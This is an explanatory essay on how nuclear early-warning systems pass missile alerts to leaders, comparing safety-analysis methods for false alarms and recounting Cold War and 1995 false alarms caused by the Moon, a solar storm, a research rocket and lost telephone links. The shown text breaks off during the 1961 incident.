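# Human judgement and unforeseen false alarms in nuclear early warning

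## How a missile warning reaches the person who can order a launch

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it before the weapons arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, and Russia inherited most of the Soviet one. Early-warning systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which carries warnings up to a country's leaders and orders down to its forces. An early-warning system can fail through a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no attack, or a missed attack, which is a real attack that produces no warning or one that somebody dismisses. Either failure could be catastrophic, because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to fire their own nuclear weapons in return.

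### What the sensors detect, and when

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes and coasts the rest of the way, mostly through space. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the exhaust, so they can report a launch almost at once, but they can detect the missile only while its engines burn. The American Defense Support Program satellites, which entered service in the early 1970s, watched from orbits that matched the Earth's rotation and scanned their whole field of view about every ten seconds.

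Ground radars are the second source of warning, after satellites. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects those that bounce back from the missile or its warheads. For most radars, the target must first climb above the horizon, and how long that takes depends on the radar's location. According to the Russian arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), radar measures a trajectory more precisely than a satellite does, which lets crews estimate the scale of an attack. The Soviet Union also tried to detect launches from American soil with over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, but these worked less well than their builders had hoped and never played a significant part.

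Dual phenomenology is the rule that two types of sensor using different physical effects, such as heat and radio reflections, should both report an attack before anyone believes it. The reasoning is that a disturbance that fools one type should not usually fool the other.

Strategic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to reach their targets, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015). Podvig's *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) charted when US and Russian sensors would detect the missiles in a sample of attack scenarios. In most of them, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not detect the attack until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from two sources until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

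Part of the difference comes from submarines. American submarines can fire from waters close to Russia, and their missiles take about 15 minutes or less to arrive. Russian submarines do not patrol near the American coast, so their missiles need about 25 minutes. The rest of the difference comes from radar location, because some American radars are far forward, in Greenland and Britain, while the Russian ones are much nearer to the targets they protect. Podvig's sensor lists date from 2005 and 2006, and Russia has since spent heavily on new equipment, but that equipment cannot change how close Russia is to the waters from which American submarines can fire. The physicist Theodore Postol (2024) still put Russia's radar warning of a submarine-launched attack at 7 to 8 minutes.

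### Three times at which a country can retaliate

Leaders need different things from a warning depending on when they plan to retaliate. Launch on warning means ordering retaliation based on sensor data alone, before any weapon has exploded. Launch under attack means ordering it while an attack is under way. Riding out an attack means retaliating only after absorbing it.

The middle term, "launch under attack," is used inconsistently. American writers often use it for a decision that rests on sensor data alone. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes the US launch-under-attack posture of 1979 as one in which the president may order a strike before anyone has settled whether the warning is real. Soviet planners used the first explosion as the dividing line. The evidence for this is a set of handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov,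 who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published the notes with a translation.

| Posture | When the order to retaliate goes out | Soviet term, in Khromov's usage | Common US usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | On sensor data, before any explosion | *vstrechnyy udar* | "Launch on warning", often also "launch under attack" |
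| Launch under attack | After the first explosions, with more warheads still on the way | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | "Launch under attack" |
| Riding out an attack | After absorbing the attack | *otvetnyy udar* | "Ride-out" or "second strike" |

Even Russian specialists do not all follow Khromov's usage. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) divides nuclear strikes into first strike, launch-on-warning strike and retaliatory strike, with no separate category for a launch that waits for detonations. Any claim that one side "had launch under attack" therefore needs to specify whether a bomb had to go off first.

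The United States has kept the option of launching on sensor data. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, recounts that George W. Bush criticised the high-alert posture as a candidate and Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the arrangement. According to a US policy document that Podvig quotes, American deterrence does not rely on either launch on warning or launch under attack, and the United States keeps the capability because it complicates Russian planning.

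### The American chain

An American warning begins at a sensor site and passes to command centres, where computers search the incoming data for signs of a launch. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, outline the next steps. Software raises an alert when the data cross preset thresholds, for instance by showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. The alert goes over secure channels to centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers compare it with other sources to assess how likely the warning is to be real.

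Saltini and colleagues add that an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. That rule cannot have applied at every step of the chain throughout its history. On 3 October 1979, officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference because a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The two-sensor rule more plausibly governs when officers conclude that an attack is real than when they convene to discuss a possible one.

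Duty officers and commanders discuss a missile warning in conference calls of rising seniority. During the Cold War the lowest was the Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers at the main command centres compared their screens. The Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior commanders, and the Missile Attack Conference brought in the president. One Missile Display Conference, on 6 June 1980, lasted about two minutes, according to a log in the National Security Archive. After command centres' displays showed different numbers of incoming missiles, the National Military Command Center convened the call, heard from NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, and closed it.

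The Missile Attack Conference, the highest-level call, seems never to have been used by 1980. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated that summer's false alarms in *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980), and a column in Warrior Maven cites their finding that no such conference had ever met.

Some forces respond before the assessment is complete. Bombers on the ground are easy targets, so the military raised their alert status on any missile-warning indication, however unlikely, according to a Defense Department paper held by the National Security Archive. In the same paper, the department defends partly automating the warning system because missile flight times were too short for people alone to combine the data from many sensors.

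If the assessment reaches what Falcone and colleagues call "medium or high confidence", officials alert the White House and the president joins an emergency conference with advisers. Senior commanders explain the strike options and their consequences. Falcone and colleagues start from a 30-minute limit and subtract five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the decision. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risk, allows two minutes to launch land-based missiles and 12 to launch submarine-based ones, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes for everything else. It estimates that the president has at most 12 of those minutes. All these figures assume that the incoming missiles take about half an hour to arrive. Missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast would leave far less time.

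### The Soviet chain and the preliminary command

The Soviet chain had more levels. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it largely from interviews and a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer. Satellite data went to a divisional command centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, and other divisions ran the radars. Each division reported to the command post of the early-warning army. The army added its own assessment and forwarded the report to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which passed any warning to the General Staff. The alarm carried a label for the size of the threat, from a single target to a massive launch. Some alarms apparently went up the whole chain automatically, and the human assessments followed later.

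Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer called the leadership over a dedicated network, Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, though Podvig cautions that no reliable source establishes who had to take part. If they agreed to act, they sent a preliminary command from portable terminals, the Cheget "nuclear suitcases".

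In peacetime the Soviet system physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made this possible by opening the channels that would carry the order, but it did not itself order a launch. Leaders could send it without being certain of an attack, because it committed them to nothing irreversible. The General Staff then waited for positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only after that could the leadership order a launch, and it could also decide not to. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single detonation, as a probable accident and not retaliated.

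If leaders wait for explosions before ordering a launch, an attacker can try to kill them first. The preliminary command therefore also authorised a reserve command post to order the launch, but only if its crew had confirmation of nuclear explosions and had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. The crew could use Perimeter, a system of command missiles that would, in flight, transmit the order directly to the silos. By Podvig's reading of the documents, Perimeter never operated in a mode that could launch without any human decision, although popular accounts often describe such a "Dead Hand". Soviet officials discussed this mode in the 1980s, but Podvig concludes that it never won enough support.

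Podvig's view of how firmly the Soviet Union ruled out launching on warning has changed. In 2006 he described the option as almost certainly the main purpose of the early-warning system in a crisis. By 2019 he had adopted Khromov's account, in which the country never relied on it and a launch order could follow only after the first explosions. In his 2025 paper he holds that the system technically allowed launch on warning, but that leaders would have run an extreme risk by using it with so few minutes to decide. The safest conclusion is that the capability existed but the standard procedure did not depend on it. That procedure also changed over time. A government commission in the late 1960s recommended riding out an attack, and the Soviet Union did not begin hardening its missiles and launch systems to fire while warheads were still landing until the early 1980s.

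Present Russian practice is harder to establish. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against its territory or its allies. The 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other means of air and space attack. As Podvig describes them, neither text explicitly requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear. Taken at face value, this is a policy of launch on warning. Podvig doubts that Russia has changed its procedure to match, since the geography that made the Soviet Union wait has not changed and a vague threat may serve to keep an attacker guessing. His doubt is reasonable, but he is inferring from old constraints, and no public evidence of current procedure confirms or refutes it.

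### Two kinds of error, and three places to make one

Sensors do not report "attack" or "no attack". They report a quantity, such as the brightness of a hot spot, and designers must choose a threshold *t* above which the system raises an alarm. The two error rates are then:

- P(false alarm) = P(signal > *t*, given no attack)
- P(missed attack) = P(signal ≤ *t*, given an attack)

Raising the threshold *t* reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. As long as some harmless sources look as bright as some missiles, no setting eliminates both errors. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor also screens out many false alarms, but it takes minutes and can leave a real attack unconfirmed if one of the sensors cannot detect it. In 2006 Russia's satellites could not detect missiles launched from the Pacific, so a strict two-sensor rule would have failed to confirm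 an attack from there. Better sensors can reduce both errors together, so reducing one does not always increase the other.

US doctrine calls for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring", as quoted by the retired general Jack Shanahan in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Certainty usually takes time, so the demand for unambiguous warning conflicts with the demand for timely warning, but official requirements do not acknowledge this. The Soviet Union eased the conflict by requiring less of its system. Podvig found that the system had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate, but not isolated launches. The United States eases the conflict for its bombers by setting a low threshold for a step that commanders can reverse.

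Accounts of nuclear close calls often confuse three errors that occur at different points in the chain. A false sensor report is machine output that indicates missiles where there are none, like the one from Mount Hebo. A false assessment is a judgement by the responsible officers that such a report is probably real. A mistaken launch is retaliation for an attack that never happened. A false report does not necessarily lead to a false assessment. When a false alert set some US defences in motion in November 1979, officials treated it sceptically and did not think it urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders, according to a news report reproduced in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

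A mistaken launch can also start from an unauthorised act or a fault in the command system, but Podvig considers a launch caused by a false warning the hardest to prevent. Designers can make a command system detect an abnormal launch attempt, but after a convincing false warning, every later step runs as it would in a real attack, so there is nothing abnormal to detect.

Whether a false assessment can lead directly to a mistaken launch depends on the launch posture. Under launch on warning, a president who believes the report can order a strike immediately. Under the Soviet procedure, leaders who believed a false alarm could have sent the preliminary command, but the General Staff would then have waited for explosions before launching, and a false alarm would have produced none.

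## Threat models and the methods for listing what can go wrong

A brightness threshold separates missiles from harmless heat sources only if designers have guessed correctly how bright the harmless ones get. Guesses like this make up the system's threat model, the designers' list of what the system may encounter, hostile or not, and how each will appear to its sensors. Part of this list is written down, and the rest is implicit in the equipment's settings and the crews' training.

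A failure mode is one particular way in which a part or procedure can go wrong, such as a satellite detector element sticking at "hot". The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Reporting an attack when none is under way is one such hazard. An unforeseen input is a signal or situation that the threat model omits or whose appearance it describes wrongly. It can produce a false alarm even when every part works as designed, so a search for broken parts will not reveal it.

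Designers can miss a cause of false alarms in at least two ways, which need different remedies. They may fail to list it at all. An analyst who has never thought about burning gas wells cannot check whether one would cross the threshold. Designers may also list a cause but misjudge how it will appear. For example, if they know that civilian rockets resemble missiles, they may program the computer to ignore launches from known spaceports. A civilian rocket launched from a ship will then look like a missile from a submarine. Reviewers will struggle to catch this mistake because they will see "civilian rockets" on the list and assume the problem has been handled.

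Designers may also list a cause but judge it too rare to guard against. An input from that cause is still foreseen, and better data on the cause's frequency could correct their judgement, but such data cannot help with a cause that nobody has listed.

One team may also know something that another team's list leaves out. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on its landing legs also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The software engineers had set it to start early to even out the processor's load. The software registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

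### A toy warning system

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, put the number of safety analysis methods in industrial use at over 100. Four of the best known are failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees, the hazard and operability study, and systems-theoretic process analysis. All four are still current: VDA (2025), the German car industry's association, covers them in its guide to risk analysis. An imaginary warning system with four parts makes them easier to compare:

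- A satellite reports any hot spot brighter than a set threshold.
- A radar reports any object on a ballistic path.
- A computer raises an alarm when a radar track fits a hot spot from the previous 15 minutes. It also sends the position of each hot spot to the radar, which then searches the matching patch of sky at a lower threshold.
- An operator reads the alarm and either reports an attack up the chain or rejects it.

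### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with a system's parts and works upwards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps: divide the system into components, assign each its function, list the ways each can fail and the causes and effects, score the risks, and specify countermeasures. The score is the product of severity, probability and detectability, each rated from 1 to 5, so it ranges from 1 to 125. The analyst has to supply the list of parts, a description of what each should do, and enough experience to imagine how it might fail.

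In the toy system, an analyst would find a detector element that sticks at "hot", receiver noise that forms a false track, a computer chip that switches on the alarm when it fails, and an operator who accepts an alarm without checking it. The chip deserves particular attention because it can produce an alarm with no report from either sensor.

In FMEA, which Ericson (1999) calls a "bottom up single thread analysis", analysts consider one failure at a time. They will note that a stuck detector cannot raise an alarm without a matching radar track, but may never ask how often the two coincide. The method also won't lead them to a false alarm caused by a rocket launched from a ship, because no part of the system fails in that case.

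### Fault trees

An analyst building a fault tree starts from the accident and works down to its causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to evaluate the safety of the launch control system for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, according to *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*. The analyst picks one unwanted event, works out which combinations of events could cause it, joins them with "and" and "or", and breaks down each cause the same way until only basic events remain. Finally, the analyst finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the unwanted one.

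For the toy system, let the unwanted event be that the operator reports an attack when there is none. Let A be a false hot spot from the satellite, B a matching false track from the radar, C a computer fault that raises the alarm by itself, and D the operator's acceptance of the alarm. Then:

false alarm = D and (C or (A and B))

The minimal cut sets are {C, D} and {A, B, D}. The analyst can now attach numbers. Suppose the satellite reports 10 false hot spots a year, a matching false track follows one in 10,000 of them, the computer fault occurs once in 1,000 years, and the operator accepts one false alarm in 20. These figures are invented, but the method of combining them is standard:

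- {A, B, D}: 10 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year
- {C, D}: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year

The total is 0.0001 false alarms a year, or one in 10,000 years.

A fault tree can include combinations of faults that FMEA misses, but the analyst still has to supply the unwanted event, the causes, the logic and the numbers. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a NASA manual, a fault tree covers only the faults "assessed to be realistic by the analyst", not all possible causes of failure. The ship-launched rocket would appear in the tree only if the analyst had already thought of it.

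### Hazard and operability study

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways the system could deviate from its design. According to Sulaman and colleagues, the team usually consists of five or six analysts from different disciplines, under a leader. The team normally applies a set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", to each flow in the system. It needs a specification of how the system should behave, and members who know different parts of the system well.

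For example, the team can apply these words to the flow of hot spots from the satellite to the computer. For "no", they ask what the operator sees if the link fails, which may be an empty screen that looks the same as a quiet day. For "more", they consider far more hot spots than usual during forest fire season. For "late", they consider a hot spot that arrives after its radar track, so that the computer fails to match them and misses a real attack.

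The most useful question here, prompted by the guide word "other than", is what else could look like a missile's exhaust. The team can answer it only from what its members know. The specification also limits what the method can find. If it defines anything that rises on a ballistic path from the open sea as a missile, then a computer that raises the alarm over a civilian rocket has not deviated from its design.

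### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which parts interact dangerously even though none has failed. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers first used the systems theory behind it on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. At least one later application was close to early warning. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites a 2006 system-theoretic hazard analysis of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System.

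The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the toy system, one loss is retaliation for an attack that never happened, and the matching hazard is a report of an attack when there is none. Next comes a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways:

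| How a command can be unsafe | The operator's report of an attack |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Missiles are in flight and the operator reports nothing |
| Given when it should not be | The operator reports an attack when there is none |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The report reaches leaders too late for them to act |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator leaves the warning in force after learning that it is false |

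Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe command might occur. One common reason is that the person or computer giving it has a false picture of the situation, because information is wrong, misread, late or missing. In the toy system, the operator believes that two sensors have detected the attack separately, but the diagram shows an arrow from the computer to the radar. Following it, the analyst finds that the radar lowers its threshold wherever the satellite has reported a hot spot, so ordinary noise can pass for confirmation. If this raises the chance of a matching false track from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the rate of false alarms rises about fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to about 0.005 a year, with no failure in the radar or the computer. A fault tree could include this link only if its author already knew about it.

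Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories of unsafe command as "provably complete", but this completeness does not extend to the causes. An analyst considering wrong information as a cause still has to think of a rocket launched from a ship. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that a control structure does not typically capture purely physical or geometric relationships. This is a serious gap for an early-warning satellite, because what its sensor detects depends partly on the relative positions of the satellite, the Earth and the Sun.

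More recently, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presented a formal procedure meant to make the last step less dependent on the analyst's imagination. It is meant to help newcomers who get stuck and to let analysts check their scenarios for gaps. The amount of work remains a problem for any method that examines interactions. The American NC3 system has over 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. That gives at least 19,900 possible pairs.

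### Comparisons on real systems

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more. They advocate the method and give no figures to support the claim, and at least one published comparison contradicts it.

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars, in which a radar and a camera feed a controller that warns the driver and then brakes. Its structure is close to that of the toy warning system. They identified 30 distinct hazards, and their diagram shows 13 on both lists, 9 from STPA alone and 8 from FMEA alone. Their detailed table gives a different split, because in two cases a pair of FMEA hazards matches a single STPA hazard. Counting each hazard once, the two lists share 11, STPA adds 11 and FMEA adds 8. Each method therefore missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards.

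The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA caught 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list. If it caught half of all the hazards that exist, and it found 19, then there are about 38 in total, eight of them on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two samples in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that a hazard missed by one method is no harder than any other to find with the second, whereas both would miss a hazard outside the analysts' experience. Neither analysis found any hazard from human error, which the researchers attributed to the small role people play in the system.

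Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods below to derive safety requirements for software, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

| Mean result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
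| Share of requirement types covered | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The shares in the first row add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again whenever another method produced it. If so, the row measures how much each method produced, not how much of a common list it covered. The coverage of types is more informative, and even STPA left out 30% of the types. The experiment is weak evidence about professionals because it has only nine group results, all from students with little experience of safety analysis.

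Both studies scored each method against the combined list of hazards from all the methods, so a hazard that all of them missed could not lower any score. A stricter test would compare the lists with what later goes wrong in service. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) recommends such studies but concedes that they are difficult to conduct. Another option is to have analysts examine a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions a blind study of this kind on a reactor's coolant injection system. Leveson and Thomas report that in some blind cases only STPA revealed the cause of the accident. That would be better evidence for STPA than a longer list of hazards, but it would not mean that STPA finds every hazard. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled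 Systems* (2023), an extended version of the method found hazards that the standard one had missed, but it took more time and was more complex.

### What one missing cause does to the calculated rate

Suppose the designers of the toy system have found the link between the computer and the radar and removed it. The listed causes again add up to 0.0001 false alarms a year. Now suppose that an unlisted cause, such as a civilian rocket launched from a ship, deceives the whole system, operator included, once in 20 years. The true rate is:

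0.0001 + 1/20 = 0.0501 false alarms a year

This is about 500 times the calculated rate. Over 30 years of service, the designers would expect a 0.3% chance of at least one false alarm, but the real chance would be about 78%.

More work on the listed causes would barely help. Halving their combined rate would reduce the true rate only from 0.0501 to 0.05005, or about a tenth of one per cent. If the listed causes have a combined rate *L* and the unlisted ones *U*, the true rate is 1 + *U*/*L* times the calculated one. As designers suppress the causes they know, *L* shrinks and their figure may become more misleading. An omission matters little only if its rate is small compared with *L*. A missing cause that struck once in 10,000 years would make the true rate twice the calculated one.

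### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a similar problem with automatic brakes that engage when nothing is in the way. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though no part has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes these dangers to incomplete requirements or technical limitations, which cause dangerous behaviour when a particular circumstance, the triggering condition, occurs. In the toy system, the incomplete requirement is the rule that civilian rockets come only from known spaceports, and the triggering condition is the launch from a ship.

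The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. The toy system could supply an example of each:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A forest fire, which produces no radar track | A rocket from a known spaceport that the computer fails to recognise if the launch notice arrives late |
| **Unknown** | A burning gas well that nobody considered but that is too dim to cross the threshold | A civilian rocket launched from a ship |

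Testing is meant to shrink the unknown unsafe group. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian-detection system, describes how testers look for unknown unsafe scenarios. Each one they find becomes a known unsafe scenario, which developers can then try to make safe. They repeat this "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", a phrase quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

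*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each group represents the number of scenarios, not the risk they pose. Testers could find 99 out of 100 unknown scenarios and miss the one that occurs every 20 years.

For the scenarios that remain unknown, developers have to rely on statistics. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of unnecessary emergency braking, which is the car's equivalent of a false alarm. Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate of such events, and α the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than that. The developers must then run the system without a single event for a distance or time of:

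τ = −ln(α) / *A*

For the toy system, with *A* at 0.0001 a year and α at 5%, this comes to about 30,000 years without a false alarm. Even ruling out a rate of 0.05 a year would take 60 years. Ten years without a false alarm would prove little, because a system with a true rate of 0.0501 a year has a 61% chance of achieving that. If a false alarm occurs, the system fails the test, and the developers have to start a new test after any redesign.

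Carmakers can shorten the wait by driving many test cars at once, but a country has only one early-warning system. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and that the test covers the relevant scenarios, and years of peacetime operation do not cover a crisis. Missed attacks are even harder to test for because there are no real attacks to observe. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce field testing for cars. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing.

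Developers can also search for unknown scenarios by generating them artificially, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several attempts. Because a generator combines factors that its programmers have chosen, such as weather, lighting and road conditions, it can produce combinations that nobody had considered but is much less likely to introduce a new factor.

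It may also be impractical to finish the search. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that triggering events have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many very rare causes together account for much of the risk. Suppose the toy system's missing 0.05 false alarms a year came from 1,000 separate causes, each striking once in 20,000 years. Fixing one would reduce the rate by only a thousandth. To bring the rate from unlisted causes down to 0.0001 a year, the designers would have to find and fix 998 of them, and waiting for false alarms would reveal only about one every 20 years.

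## False alarms from causes the designers had left out

Builders of early-warning systems have found many of the gaps in their threat models only after a false alarm. Of seven false alarms between 1960 and 1995, three had causes outside the system (the Moon, the Sun and a research rocket), and four came from the system's own wiring, computers and crews. In two of the seven, no sensor or computer reported any missiles. Commanders suspected an attack in 1961 because their lines to the radars had gone dead, and in 1967 because interference had blinded the radars.

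### The Moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

In 1960 the United States was bringing into service the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of large radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. The first stood at Thule in Greenland. A pulsed radar works out an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Because the radar keeps sending pulses, its computer also has to match each echo to a pulse. The simplest rule is to assume that an echo came from the latest pulse. This works as long as nothing beyond the radar's intended range returns an echo strong enough to detect.

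On 5 October the Moon rose in front of the radar. It is about 380,000 km away, but it is so large that a powerful radar can detect its echo, which arrives about two and a half seconds after the pulse that caused it. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds (a round figure, not Thule's actual setting). While the echo is travelling, for 2.533 seconds, the radar sends 63 more pulses. The echo arrives 0.0133 seconds after the last of them, so the computer places the object at:

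300,000 km/s × 0.0133 s / 2 ≈ 2,000 km

That is a plausible distance for a missile.

According to the computer scientist Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the station sent NORAD a top-priority warning of a missile attack. The Canadian air marshal in command ordered checks, which took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead describes an error that officials understood quickly. BMEWS gave only about 15 minutes' warning, so if Thompson's figure is right, real missiles would have been landing by the time the checks were finished. Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), adds that the air marshal, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York, at the United Nations, which made an attack that day hard to believe.

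Thompson does not describe the repair. One standard remedy is to vary the interval between pulses. At 41 milliseconds, the Moon would appear to be about 4,850 km away, while a missile at 2,000 km would appear at its true distance on either setting. A computer can compare the two readings and discard any echo whose apparent distance jumps. This is simple once somebody has thought of such a distant target. US Army engineers had deliberately bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, so a lack of scientific knowledge does not explain the omission.

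### The solar storm, 23 May 1967

By 1967 BMEWS had three radar stations, in Greenland, Alaska and northern England. They relied on faint echoes, which a strong transmitter on the same frequencies could drown out. Officers expected interference that strong to come from Soviet jamming, which might come before an attack. Interference at all three stations at once looked especially suspicious because they were thousands of kilometres apart.

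On 23 May 1967 the Sun produced one of the strongest radio bursts of the century. All three radar stations had the Sun in view and appeared to be jammed. Commanders who believed that the Soviet Union was jamming their radars had good reason to prepare their bombers. Delores Knipp and colleagues (2016) reconstruct the episode from records and retired officers' memories in *The May 1967 Great Storm and Radio Disruption Event*.

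The Air Force had started forecasting solar activity only a few years earlier. Its forecasters told NORAD that the Sun was the likely cause, and Knipp and colleagues believe that this stopped commanders from escalating. Observatories recorded the burst, so the evidence for it is strong. How close commanders came to launching aircraft is less certain, because the evidence for that depends more on people's memories.

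The Air Force afterwards expanded its solar monitoring, which let officers check whether the Sun was interfering with radars before they concluded that an enemy was responsible.

### The Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

A research rocket can look much like a ballistic missile on radar, so countries announce such launches in advance. Norway did this before a launch from its Andøya range in January 1995, and its notice included the areas where ships should watch for falling debris. The arrangement relied on a notice sent to Russia reaching the crews at Russian radars.

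The rocket, a Black Brant XII, lifted off at about 06:24 UTC on 25 January to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from Andøya, so crews who remembered earlier launches would not have recognised it.

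By all indications, the early-warning system generated an alarm and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, had never received the notice. He calls the rest of the story disputed and does not establish what convinced officers that the rocket was harmless. Further tracking would probably have been enough to convince them, since the rocket was flying north from Norway, away from Russian territory.

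The Russian news agency Interfax, citing a source in the defence ministry, initially reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. It withdrew the story about an hour later.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his Cheget terminal, the "nuclear suitcase", to talk to military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active on 25 January, and a 2014 message to Podvig from Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. The message is not strong evidence, but Yeltsin had an obvious interest in appearing to be in control, and his statement needs better support than it has. Even if the terminals were active, he and the military leaders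 could have done no more than send the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

Norway updated its notification procedures afterwards, which would help if the original notice was unclear or went to the wrong office. If the notice got lost inside Russia, only Russian officials could fix the problem.

### The lost links, 24 November 1961

Designers can inspect their own equipment, but they cannot control outside causes of false alarms, such as the Moon or a foreign rocket range. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, relied on a similar distinction in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It judged that NORAD could have prevented its computer failures of 1979 and 1980, but expected false radar reports of launches to recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Yet designers have also missed causes inside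 the system, as a failure of the telephone lines had shown in 1961.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles from a headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, had several lines to NORAD and to the Thule radar. Its officers believed the lines were separate, so although one might fail by accident, losing them all at once would suggest that an attack had destroyed the sites at the other end.

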